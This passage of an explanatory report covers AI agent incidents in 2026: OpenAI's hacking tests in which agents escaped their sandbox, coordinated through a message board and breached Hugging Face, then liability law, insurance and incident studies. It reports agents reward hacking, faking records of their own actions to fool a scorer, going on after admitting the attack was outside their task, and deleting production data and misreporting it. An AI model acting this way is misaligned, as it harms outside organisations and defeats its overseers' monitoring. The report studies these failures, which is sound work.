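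METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in information about the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not check these classifications in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate. Hugging Face's explanation is therefore partly right but incomplete.

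Neither motive involved damaging Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's reconstruction, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One transcript reads, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. METR's search found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

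OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If cheating earns a high score, the model learns to cheat, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and received a good score. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as the run went on.

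### Warnings from May onwards

Impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents had already occurred together in training, although OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that required all three. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking other agents to upload it, and others soon found the note and added their own. Later that month, agents used strangers' exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. Around the same time, one of the company's teams noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access.

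On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. They decided they did not need to stop the test. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the service, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it.

OpenAI then took the service offline, blocked the flaw that the agents had used, and reported it to the software's maker, JFrog. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and early on 8 July agents got back onto the internet through a different flaw. The company had treated the first flaw as the whole problem, although the same models, given the same impossible tasks, were likely to look for another. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message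 board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

Staff at Two Sigma had likewise reported the open database long before anyone misused it. At both companies, the people who could have stopped the harm did not act on the reports. Another security test would not necessarily have helped. At OpenAI, a rule requiring staff to halt any test whose agents had left their sandbox would have stopped the activity in May or June.

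### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym tests on 19 July and blocked new ones the next day. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July the company reported that it had shut down every workload using the family of research models involved, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it.

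Its longer-term changes include:

- **Isolation.** High-risk tests must run in separate virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls and no route to the open internet.
- **Monitoring.** Software reads models' chains of thought and actions during training and testing. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.
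- **Training.** OpenAI is setting thresholds of bad behaviour at which it will intervene in a training run.
- **Responsibility.** A new procedure is to specify who can stop a test and who has to tell affected outsiders.

Some of these controls are still in development, including a tool that automatically ends a test when nobody answers an alert. The training changes reflect OpenAI's view, reported in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as their developers intend) as of security.

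OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed cheating so openly, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so detecting the same behaviour is an easy test. A model that wrote less about its plans would be harder to catch.

The company also reports that models can become more than 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they run with the instructions and software used in its products. These are preliminary results from its own experiments. Even if they are right, a hundredfold reduction would leave seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent's discovery on 11 July was enough to draw in hundreds of others. Research models also often run without those protections, as they did in this test.

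### What outsiders have verified

Outsiders have checked parts of OpenAI's account of what happened, but much less of its claim to have fixed the problem. JFrog worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws in its software and test the repairs. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers.

METR's investigation was more independent. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited the review to events up to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It also excluded the safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the planned fixes, and kept the right to remove non-public information from the published text. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where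 the report notes otherwise.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had been deceptive. In at least 96 transcripts, an agent had faked parts of the record of its own actions while testing ways to fool the scorer. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to find.

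METR has called for wider investigations that would also trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a developer's fixes address the causes. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months. For this incident, investigators would also need access to the main model, which OpenAI has locked away as a sensible precaution. Outsiders therefore can't rerun the test to see how the model would behave under the new controls.

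### Anthropic, Medicare and RubyGems

Anthropic's tests also reached real organisations, and the company disclosed that its models had breached three during evaluations it had misconfigured. OpenAI's agents had to defeat working controls to get out, whereas a laboratory can look for configuration errors before it starts a test. The simplest way to check that a test environment is isolated is to try to reach an outside system from inside it.

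In June 2026, agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not receive a report of it until September. Hugging Face noticed an intrusion into its own systems within days. An organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the laboratory to tell it, and until then it can't replace exposed credentials or warn anyone whose data is at risk.

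The origin of a May 2026 attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, is less certain. Independent researchers claim that an AI laboratory's agents carried it out. OpenAI's report describes its agents using outside services that month but does not mention the attack. The omission proves little, since the report covers only the Hugging Face incident and the events leading up to it. In that incident, both companies had records of the same stolen credentials, so each could check the other's account. Outside researchers can rarely make that comparison unless a laboratory gives them its logs.

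## 2025 to 2026: who pays under law, contract and insurance

By 20 July 2026, Hugging Face knew whose agents had broken into its systems. Knowing which company ran an agent doesn't settle who must pay for the damage, especially when several firms helped build and operate it.

Suppose a dental clinic in California rents an AI office agent from a software vendor. The agent uses a language model from a separate developer and runs on a third company's cloud servers. A receptionist asks the agent to merge duplicate patient records, but it deletes the whole patient database and the backups stored beside it. The clinic loses $100,000 in cancelled appointments and spends $50,000 rebuilding its records. Before the records are rebuilt, a dentist gives penicillin to a patient whose allergy note has disappeared, and she has to be hospitalized.

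The clinic wants its $150,000 back and the patient wants compensation for her injury, but neither can sue the AI agent. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Both could instead sue the vendor, the model developer or the cloud provider, and the patient could also sue the clinic.

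### The clinic's contract

The clinic's most direct claim is against the vendor for breach of contract. Software contracts commonly cap damages, often at a year's fees. With that cap, if the clinic pays $1,000 a month, it can recover at most $12,000 and has to absorb the other $138,000. Many contracts also exclude lost income, which would rule out the claim for cancelled appointments.

Mayer Brown's *The Risks And Disputes That May Arise In Agentic AI* (2026) describes two ways a customer might try to escape such limits. The customer could argue that the provider was grossly negligent, which may lift the cap, or that false promises about what the agent could do led it to sign. Gross negligence requires much more than an ordinary mistake. The clinic would have a reasonable case if the vendor had ignored its own engineers' warning that the agent could delete backups.

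The vendor may be unable to recover its loss from the model developer. According to Dickinson Wright, one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the developer uses similar terms, the vendor pays the clinic up to the cap and recovers nothing.

None of these contracts binds the patient, because she didn't sign them. She can sue the clinic for the full value of her injury, and the clinic can then seek reimbursement from the vendor. Mayer Brown expects such disputes to depend on the contract's wording, the agent's design and safeguards, and the customer's changes and instructions. Responsibility for prompt injection is equally unsettled. If a line hidden in a patient's email had caused the deletion, the clinic would say the vendor should have blocked it, and the vendor would say the clinic accepted that risk when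 it let the agent read strangers' email.

### Negligence and what a careful company should foresee

The clinic has no contract with the model developer or the cloud provider, so it would have to sue them for negligence. It would first need to show that they owed it a duty of care.

In many American states, a business generally can't recover purely financial losses in negligence unless it also suffered an injury or property damage, or had a special relationship with the defendant. Courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property. This rule doesn't block the patient's claim because she was physically hurt, and her dentist clearly owed her a duty.

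To decide whether a defendant took reasonable care, American judges sometimes use a comparison from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which

$$B < P \times L$$

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident without it, and *L* is the loss. Suppose separate backups and a confirmation step would cost the vendor $1,500 a year for this customer. With a loss of $150,000, the precaution is worth taking if the yearly chance of a deletion is above 1%.

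In early 2025 a vendor could have argued that this chance seemed negligible. That became harder to argue after Replit's agent deleted a live database that July, and harder still after PocketOS lost its data and backups in April 2026. These incidents don't establish the value of *P*, but they make it difficult to call the accident unforeseeable. They also point to inexpensive precautions, such as Replit's separation of development and production databases.

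The same reports also count against the clinic, because it could have read them too. A jury might assign the clinic 40% of the fault for giving the agent an administrator's password and keeping no backup of its own. In a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault, the clinic would then recover $90,000 of its $150,000.

A claimant may not need to prove what went wrong inside the model. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the legal scholar Anat Lior argues that a court can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when an autonomous car runs a red light. The clinic could make a similar argument about an agent that deletes every record when asked to remove duplicates. However, the inference shows only that something went wrong, so the vendor and the model developer could still blame each other.

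### The case for strict liability

Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, told Axios that American courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Claimants would then have to prove that the maker was careless in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while standards for reasonable AI safety are still developing.

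That difficulty is one argument for strict liability, because the companies know far more about their tests than the clinic does. Another is that some accidents still happen after a company has taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose a careful vendor's agent wipes the database of one in every 10,000 customers each year, at an average cost of $150,000. The expected loss is $15 per customer per year. Negligence law leaves that loss with the unlucky customers, whereas strict liability would shift it to the vendor, which would include it in the price and gain from finding a way to prevent such accidents for less than they cost. The vendor's agent would also cost more than a safer competitor's, so customers might choose the competitor.

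The main argument against strict liability is that it could make useful products expensive or keep them off the market. The $15 estimate requires a known failure rate, which companies rarely have for a new agent. Customers might also take less care if somebody else always paid, although a court could reduce their damages when they were at fault. Strict liability still requires a rule for dividing the damages among the companies involved. Axios gives the example of a business that builds an agent on an open model hosted in someone else's cloud. The model's maker may have no contract with that business and no way to monitor how it uses the model.

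Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. That only works if companies expect courts to examine their tests. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* could not examine the airline's.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, defendants in California have not been able to escape liability by arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) applies this rule to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant. In the example, it would cover the model developer, the vendor and the clinic. It might not cover a cloud provider that only rented out servers, but such a provider would have little reason to use the defence.

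The rule doesn't make any of these companies liable, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. The vendor could argue that the clinic's administrator password caused the loss, or that nobody could have predicted the deletion. The second argument is close to the prohibited one, because unpredictable choices by the agent are much of what people mean by autonomy. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two, and published incidents will probably influence their decisions.

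TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected that an earlier draft might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available. The analysis found no example of a defendant succeeding with the autonomy defence. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's, so the law's practical effect so far may be mostly to rule out the defence before an American court accepts it.

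### When software counts as a product

The patient could have a product liability claim against the vendor or the model developer, without having to prove carelessness, if the law treats the agent as a product. American courts have traditionally been reluctant to treat software or information as a product.

In May 2025, by contrast, a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over a chatbot app proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. The judge limited the product-liability claims to the app's design, excluding the ideas its characters expressed. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component, the position a model developer would occupy in the dental example. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026 without disclosing the terms, so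 no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Sen. Josh Hawley's office, describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products throughout the United States. Even that would not necessarily help the clinic, because American product liability also tends to exclude purely financial losses.

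The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, explicitly includes software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The manufacturer of a defective product and the maker of a defective component are both liable without proof of carelessness. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can't use contract terms to exclude this liability.

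If the clinic were in Germany, the directive would treat its two kinds of loss very differently.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The patient's allergic reaction | Yes, as a personal injury |
| Psychological harm to the patient | Yes, if it is medically recognised |
| A patient's private photographs, if the agent destroyed them too | Yes, because they are not professional data |
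| The clinic's deleted records | No, because the clinic used them professionally |
| Cancelled appointments | No, because they are a purely financial loss |

Only individuals can claim under the directive, which excludes a company such as the clinic. A dentist who owned the practice personally would also fail, because the directive leaves out data used for professional purposes and property used exclusively for them. It is meant to protect people who are injured or lose their own belongings, and it leaves commercial losses to contracts and national law. It would therefore not have covered most of the business losses from agents in 2025 and 2026, including PocketOS's.

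### Computer-misuse law and Amazon v. Perplexity

The clinic gave the agent access to its database, so the deletion was probably not hacking. If the agent found a password for the clinic's payment processor, logged in without permission and deleted records there, the processor might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. The processor would have to show that a defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

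The hard part is proving intent, because the receptionist wanted to merge some records and the vendor didn't know what its agent was doing. Congress wrote the law for people who mean to break in, and a program's use of an unauthorised route doesn't show that anyone meant it to take that route.

A dispute between Amazon and Perplexity raises the related question of who "accesses" a website when an agent uses it. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for its users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the store, and sued in November 2025 after Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon while the case continued.

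On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled that order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) attributes the result to the product's design. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for shopping with an AI assistant.

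The ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win under the CFAA and a similar California law, so it does not give AI companies general protection. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result could change if a company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the website directly. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as saying they did not consider whether Perplexity could avoid liability in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. Amazon can also enforce its terms of service against its customers, so the user may be more exposed to liability than the company that built the assistant.

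The case is ongoing. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon filed an amended complaint later that month. Amazon claims that Perplexity told the appeals court something that was inconsistent with information from Perplexity's own servers, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. A district judge then dismissed part of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

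The August ruling would give the dental vendor less protection than it gave Perplexity, because the vendor's agent runs in the cloud and contacts the payment processor without using the clinic's computer. OpenAI would find it even harder to use the ruling as a defense over the Hugging Face intrusion, because no customer had directed the agents involved. Both companies could still argue that they did not intend the access. A court may have to address that argument, because Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit group, has sued OpenAI under the same California law that Amazon used. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident.

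### The Hawley and Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would change the law on intent by applying parts of the CFAA to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers who failed to provide reasonable safeguards would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop offences.

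Hawley has presented his proposals as ordinary product liability. At a Senate hearing the day before the announcement, he said that the makers of a faulty product have to pay when it hurts people (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). But as MeriTalk describes the bill, its standards depend on fault. A developer with reasonable safeguards could avoid liability even if its agent broke into the payment processor. Because "reason to know" depends on what was already known about such agents, each published intrusion would make it harder for a developer to claim ignorance.

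The bill would probably not help the clinic recover its own records, because an agent that deletes data using access it was given has not hacked anything. It would matter more to the payment processor, or to a company like PocketOS, whose agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

*AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill. It was still a proposal when Dickinson Wright assessed it on 9 November, and there is no public sign that either chamber has voted on it. President Trump has repeatedly opposed further AI regulation, so the bill seems unlikely to become law for now.

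### Insurance

Companies buy liability insurance partly so that they can pay successful claims against them. Insurers set prices using past losses, but they have little reliable loss data for AI. Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) says insurers also fear extremely large claims. One faulty model update could affect thousands of customers on the same day, whereas a fire at one clinic does little to change the risk at another.

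Existing policies may already cover some of the losses in the example, but insurers could dispute which policy applies.

| Loss | Insurance that might pay | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's injury | The clinic's malpractice or general liability policy | Whether the dentist's treatment or the software caused it, and whether an AI exclusion applies |
| The clinic's $150,000 | The clinic's cyber policy | Whether it covers a mistake by an authorised program or only an attack |
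| The clinic's claim against the vendor | The vendor's errors-and-omissions policy, which covers faulty professional work | Whether the policy includes actions by AI agents |

In Andrews's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, insurance lawyer Thomas Bentz raised the same problem about injuries, saying that some AI losses don't fit neatly into either general liability or cyber insurance.

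In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available. Insurers can use them to remove some of this uncertainty, but their customers lose cover. The broadest exclusion removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, that arise from generative AI. A narrower version removes cover only for those other harms. An insurer that adopted the broad exclusion could refuse to pay for the patient's injury under the clinic's general liability policy. Econofact expects the exclusions to cause their own disputes, because it can be hard to prove whether AI was involved in a loss.

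Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI errors. In May 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, introduced a policy at Lloyd's of London. It covers legal costs and damages when a customer or another third party sues over an AI tool that has performed worse than in Armilla's initial assessment. A claim could qualify if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%. Somebody therefore has to test the system before the policy is sold, but measuring against that test also limits what the policy covers. If the vendor's agent had always deleted one database in 10,000 and still did, the deletion of the clinic's database might not count as a decline in performance.

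Insurers ask less demanding questions for ordinary policies. Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers, told Andrews that insurers are considering whether a company has rules for AI use, how it handles data and controls access, and whether it trains employees to recognise misuse. Some also look for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients, and for logs and audits of outputs. He could not confirm that any of this was yet a standard condition of cover.

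An insurer could use these questions to identify a clinic that had never considered what its agent could access. But the answers would not show whether the agent deletes a database when it encounters an unfamiliar error, or follows an instruction hidden in an email. To find that out, the insurer would need results from tests of the agent itself, run with the same tools and permissions it has at the clinic.

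## 2026: what incident catalogues and replications show

An insurer that wants to test the clinic's agent must first choose which failures to test for, and past incidents are the obvious guide. Two research teams tried to make that guide more reliable in studies from autumn 2026. One sorted hundreds of public reports by whether anyone was harmed and whether an attacker was involved. The other rebuilt reported incidents on isolated computers and tested current models on them.

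### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and press reports, and collected 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record must quote, word for word, a source that the team could open. They set aside 52 other leads that had no such source. Each record has a permanent number, which Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), the public site, compares to the CVE numbers that identify software flaws such as EchoLeak.

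The authors work for a company that sells security products for agents, and they declare this as a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collected and how they labelled them. Their employer, Anaconda (2026), announced in August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, which owns the registry's data. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so the review doesn't show whether two people would have independently chosen the same labels.

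The registry separates realised harm from demonstrated vulnerabilities, and separately records how each event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Someone observed an attack or misuse in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| An agent or other AI system failed without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Someone disclosed a flaw in a product | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers gave a demonstration | 86 | 3 |
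| Total | 487 | 184 |

Replit's deletion of SaaStr's database counts as realised harm, unlike EchoLeak. The five exceptions in the disclosure and demonstration rows are cases where research had real consequences. In one, a demonstration ran code on 16 people's computers without their consent.

### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues based their main analysis on the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. As with other counts of public incidents, nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without causing harm, so the 24% is not a failure rate.

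The share of records with realised harm also depends heavily on who publishes. One security-research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them with realised harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

Comparisons within the registry have the same problem. Disclosed flaws and research demonstrations, which almost never involve a victim, make up 76 of the 83 records about assistants but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous systems. Realised harm appears in 8% of the assistant records and 54% of the fully autonomous ones, but this difference could come entirely from what researchers choose to study rather than from autonomy itself.

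### What an attack benchmark leaves out

Kumar and colleagues recommend using the registry to find gaps in existing tests. Their example is InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that combines 17 tools an agent might use with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases, all of them indirect prompt injections. The cases correspond to three of the registry's twelve types of system: coding agents, browser agents and workplace assistants. None covers a failure without an attacker, although the registry contains 92 such failures.

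The count of 92 overstates the gap. The registry's figures imply that 44 of those failures involved physical machines that don't use generative AI, such as self-driving vehicles. No test of language-model agents could cover these. In another ten, the AI system did not take the harmful action itself. That leaves 38 failures that a broader benchmark for agents could try to imitate. InjecAgent is also meant to measure only prompt injection, so the gap matters mainly if a company treats a good score as evidence that its agent is safe in general.

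### Rebuilding an incident with a matched control

A registry can record the reported cause of a failure but can't test whether it is correct. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), Wang, Alam and colleagues at Texas A&M University tried to test reported causes with ROGUE-AI, a system in which AI agents find reports, check them against better sources and build simulations of the incidents.

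Of the 253 reports collected from January 2025 to October 2026, the sources confirmed 168 as recorded. Another 76 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. Seven remained unconfirmed, and sources contradicted the other two. In one of those two, a headline claimed that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

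Wang and colleagues then kept the 199 verified incidents in which the agent's chosen action caused the harm and that they could reproduce without training a model. Of the 72 that caused harm in real-world use, 62 involved no attacker and only two were prompt injection. By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products were prompt injection.

For nearly every rebuilt incident, the team also made a *matched control*, a second copy without the suspected hazard, to test whether that hazard caused the harm, since an agent might delete data for some unrelated reason. In the Replit case, the suspected hazard was that development work and the live app shared a database. In the rebuild, a user reports that a search function is broken, and the agent's instructions declare a code freeze. The project's automatic tests recreate a table in the production database,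 so an agent that runs them to check its repair erases 1,206 records. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. After each session, ordinary code counts the surviving records, because agents often misreport what they did.

The effect of the hazard is the difference between the two rates of harm:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard present}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{hazard removed})$$

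Across all the rebuilds, for example, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard (17.9%) and in one of 549 control sessions (0.2%), so the hazard raised the rate by about 17.7 percentage points.

In the Replit rebuild, current models erased the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Models differed widely, and GPT-5.6-luna erased nothing in 60 further sessions. The result is good evidence that a shared database can lead an agent to delete live data. It is weaker evidence about what happened in July 2025, because Replit's agent reportedly ran a command that changes a database's structure, whereas agents in the rebuild erased the records by running tests.

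### What the replications found

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on them. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. They report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but that figure includes several rounds of further work.

| When the harm first occurred | Replications |
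|---|---|
| In the main runs with the five current models | 57 |
| Only with older or weaker models | 23 |
| Only after changes to the replication | 16 |
| Never | 12 |

A replication counted if it had at least one harmful session. In the main runs, only 32 of the 108 showed a statistically clear difference from the control.

The 23 replications that needed an older or weaker model include those of Lobstar Wilde's transfer of its cryptocurrency and the payment that Grok relayed to Bankrbot. Both replications succeeded with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models no longer make these mistakes. That is probably right for the cases they repeated many times, but most replications had only 15 sessions across the five models. Even if none of the 15 caused harm, the true rate of harm could be as high as 20%.

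Of the 16 that needed changes, three worked once the agent had more turns, and eight needed a detail the original report had left out, such as whether the product automatically loads images, as in EchoLeak. The team made each change to the control as well, so a change that made every session more dangerous would have shown up there.

The 12 failures include EchoLeak and versions of the Kiro and Terraform deletions. Reports of the deletions typically give the harmful command but little of the conversation that led to it, so the builders had to guess the rest. A failed replication therefore doesn't mean the report was false.

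The rates of 18% to 33% also don't apply to ordinary use, because all of those sessions contained a hazard. The researchers also tested ten of the destructive cases in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code. Each product caused harm in three of 30 sessions, all from the same case. In that case, the user's files were stored online and the computer held only empty placeholders. The agents copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. In the Replit case, both products stopped and asked for permission.

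Results for individual incidents are less reliable than the averages. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the overall rate of harm was similar, but for five of the incidents the harm recurred in one version and not the other.

The team also recreated the start of the Hugging Face incident, when agents with impossible tasks began sending each other messages. They ran 70 agents, half of which lacked a key they needed. When a line in the configuration mentioned a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one, but none of the 70 posted when the line mentioned a read-only service instead. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though a rule forbade messages to other workers. Written rules also failed to restrain the agents used by Lemkin, Crane and Yue.

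### Warnings, confirmation and the price of a test

Agents often did harm because they had not recognised the danger. GPT-5.6-sol reviewed 164 harmful sessions from two of the models and found that in 64 of them the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard. The agent did not mention the hazard in its own text before acting in any of the 164 sessions.

The researchers therefore tried adding a warning after each tool's output, such as a note that the tests would drop the production database. They tested this on replications in which each model had usually caused harm, so the starting rates of harm were 85% to 98%.

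| Text added | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| A neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| The user's rule, repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| The hazard without its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The hazard and its consequence | 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |

The warning worked because of its content, since a neutral note of the same length made little difference. But someone has to know about a hazard to write a warning, and a company that knows its tests can erase the live database would do better to separate the two. Warnings are more useful for hazards that software can detect, such as a delete command aimed at a production address. They don't stop an agent that recognises a hazard too late or ignores it. DeepSeek's model recognised the hazard and went ahead in 22 of its 49 harmful sessions, and an added warning did not halve the harm in those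 cases.

Asking the user to confirm risky actions worked better, and none of the five models caused harm in its 27 sessions. GPT-5.6-luna finished a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234). The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation, though the two sets contained different tasks. The simulated user also approved only actions that the task called for, and real users such as Grigorev are less selective.

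Each replication cost $3.28 on average to build and run. Testing another model on the whole set costs between $0.54 and $47, depending on the model's price, so a developer could afford to repeat the tests before every release. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested after the main study, caused harm in 12% of sessions with a hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same replications. The comparison covers only 63 of the 108 replications, partly because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 others.

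### Why the two studies disagree about attacks

Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 86% of the incidents that caused real-world harm. The equivalent share in the registry varies with the records included but is always lower.

| Incidents with realised harm | Total | No attacker | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, generative systems that acted | 81 | 34 | 42% |
| Kumar and colleagues, all records | 184 | 87 | 47% |
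| Kumar and colleagues, all systems that acted, including physical machines | 124 | 77 | 62% |
| Wang and colleagues | 72 | 62 | 86% |

Some of the difference comes from scope. The registry's category for events in the wild includes misuse, so it can cover criminals who run an agent themselves, as the hackers behind GTG-1002 did. Wang and colleagues exclude incidents in which an agent did what a malicious owner wanted. They also kept collecting until October 2026. Among their 199 incidents, failures without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while attacks rose only from 50 to 59.

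The studies also differ on what counts as the agent's own action. Kumar and colleagues count an assistant as having acted if it loads a web address without anyone clicking, even if an attacker chose the address. Wang and colleagues count an incident only if a decision by the agent caused the harm, and they leave out failures of the vendor's infrastructure. That probably excludes more attacks than accidents, since an attacker may need the agent only as a route into a system. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the gap. Another model relabelled the 72 incidents without seeing the original labels, and for 66 of them it agreed on whether there was an attacker.

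Both studies count each event once, however many people it affects. The tampered release of Cline, with about 4,000 downloads, would have the same weight as the incident with Summer Yue's inbox. Attacks might therefore make up a larger share if the studies counted victims instead. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an unsolved problem, because record-keepers have no agreed rule for whether repeated failures, or harm spread over many users of one model, are one incident or many. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published by the security company Cyera, counted 188 cases by May 2026 in which agents caused damage without an attacker. That is about twice the registry's number, although the registry's search continued until September.

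### Does manipulation matter less?

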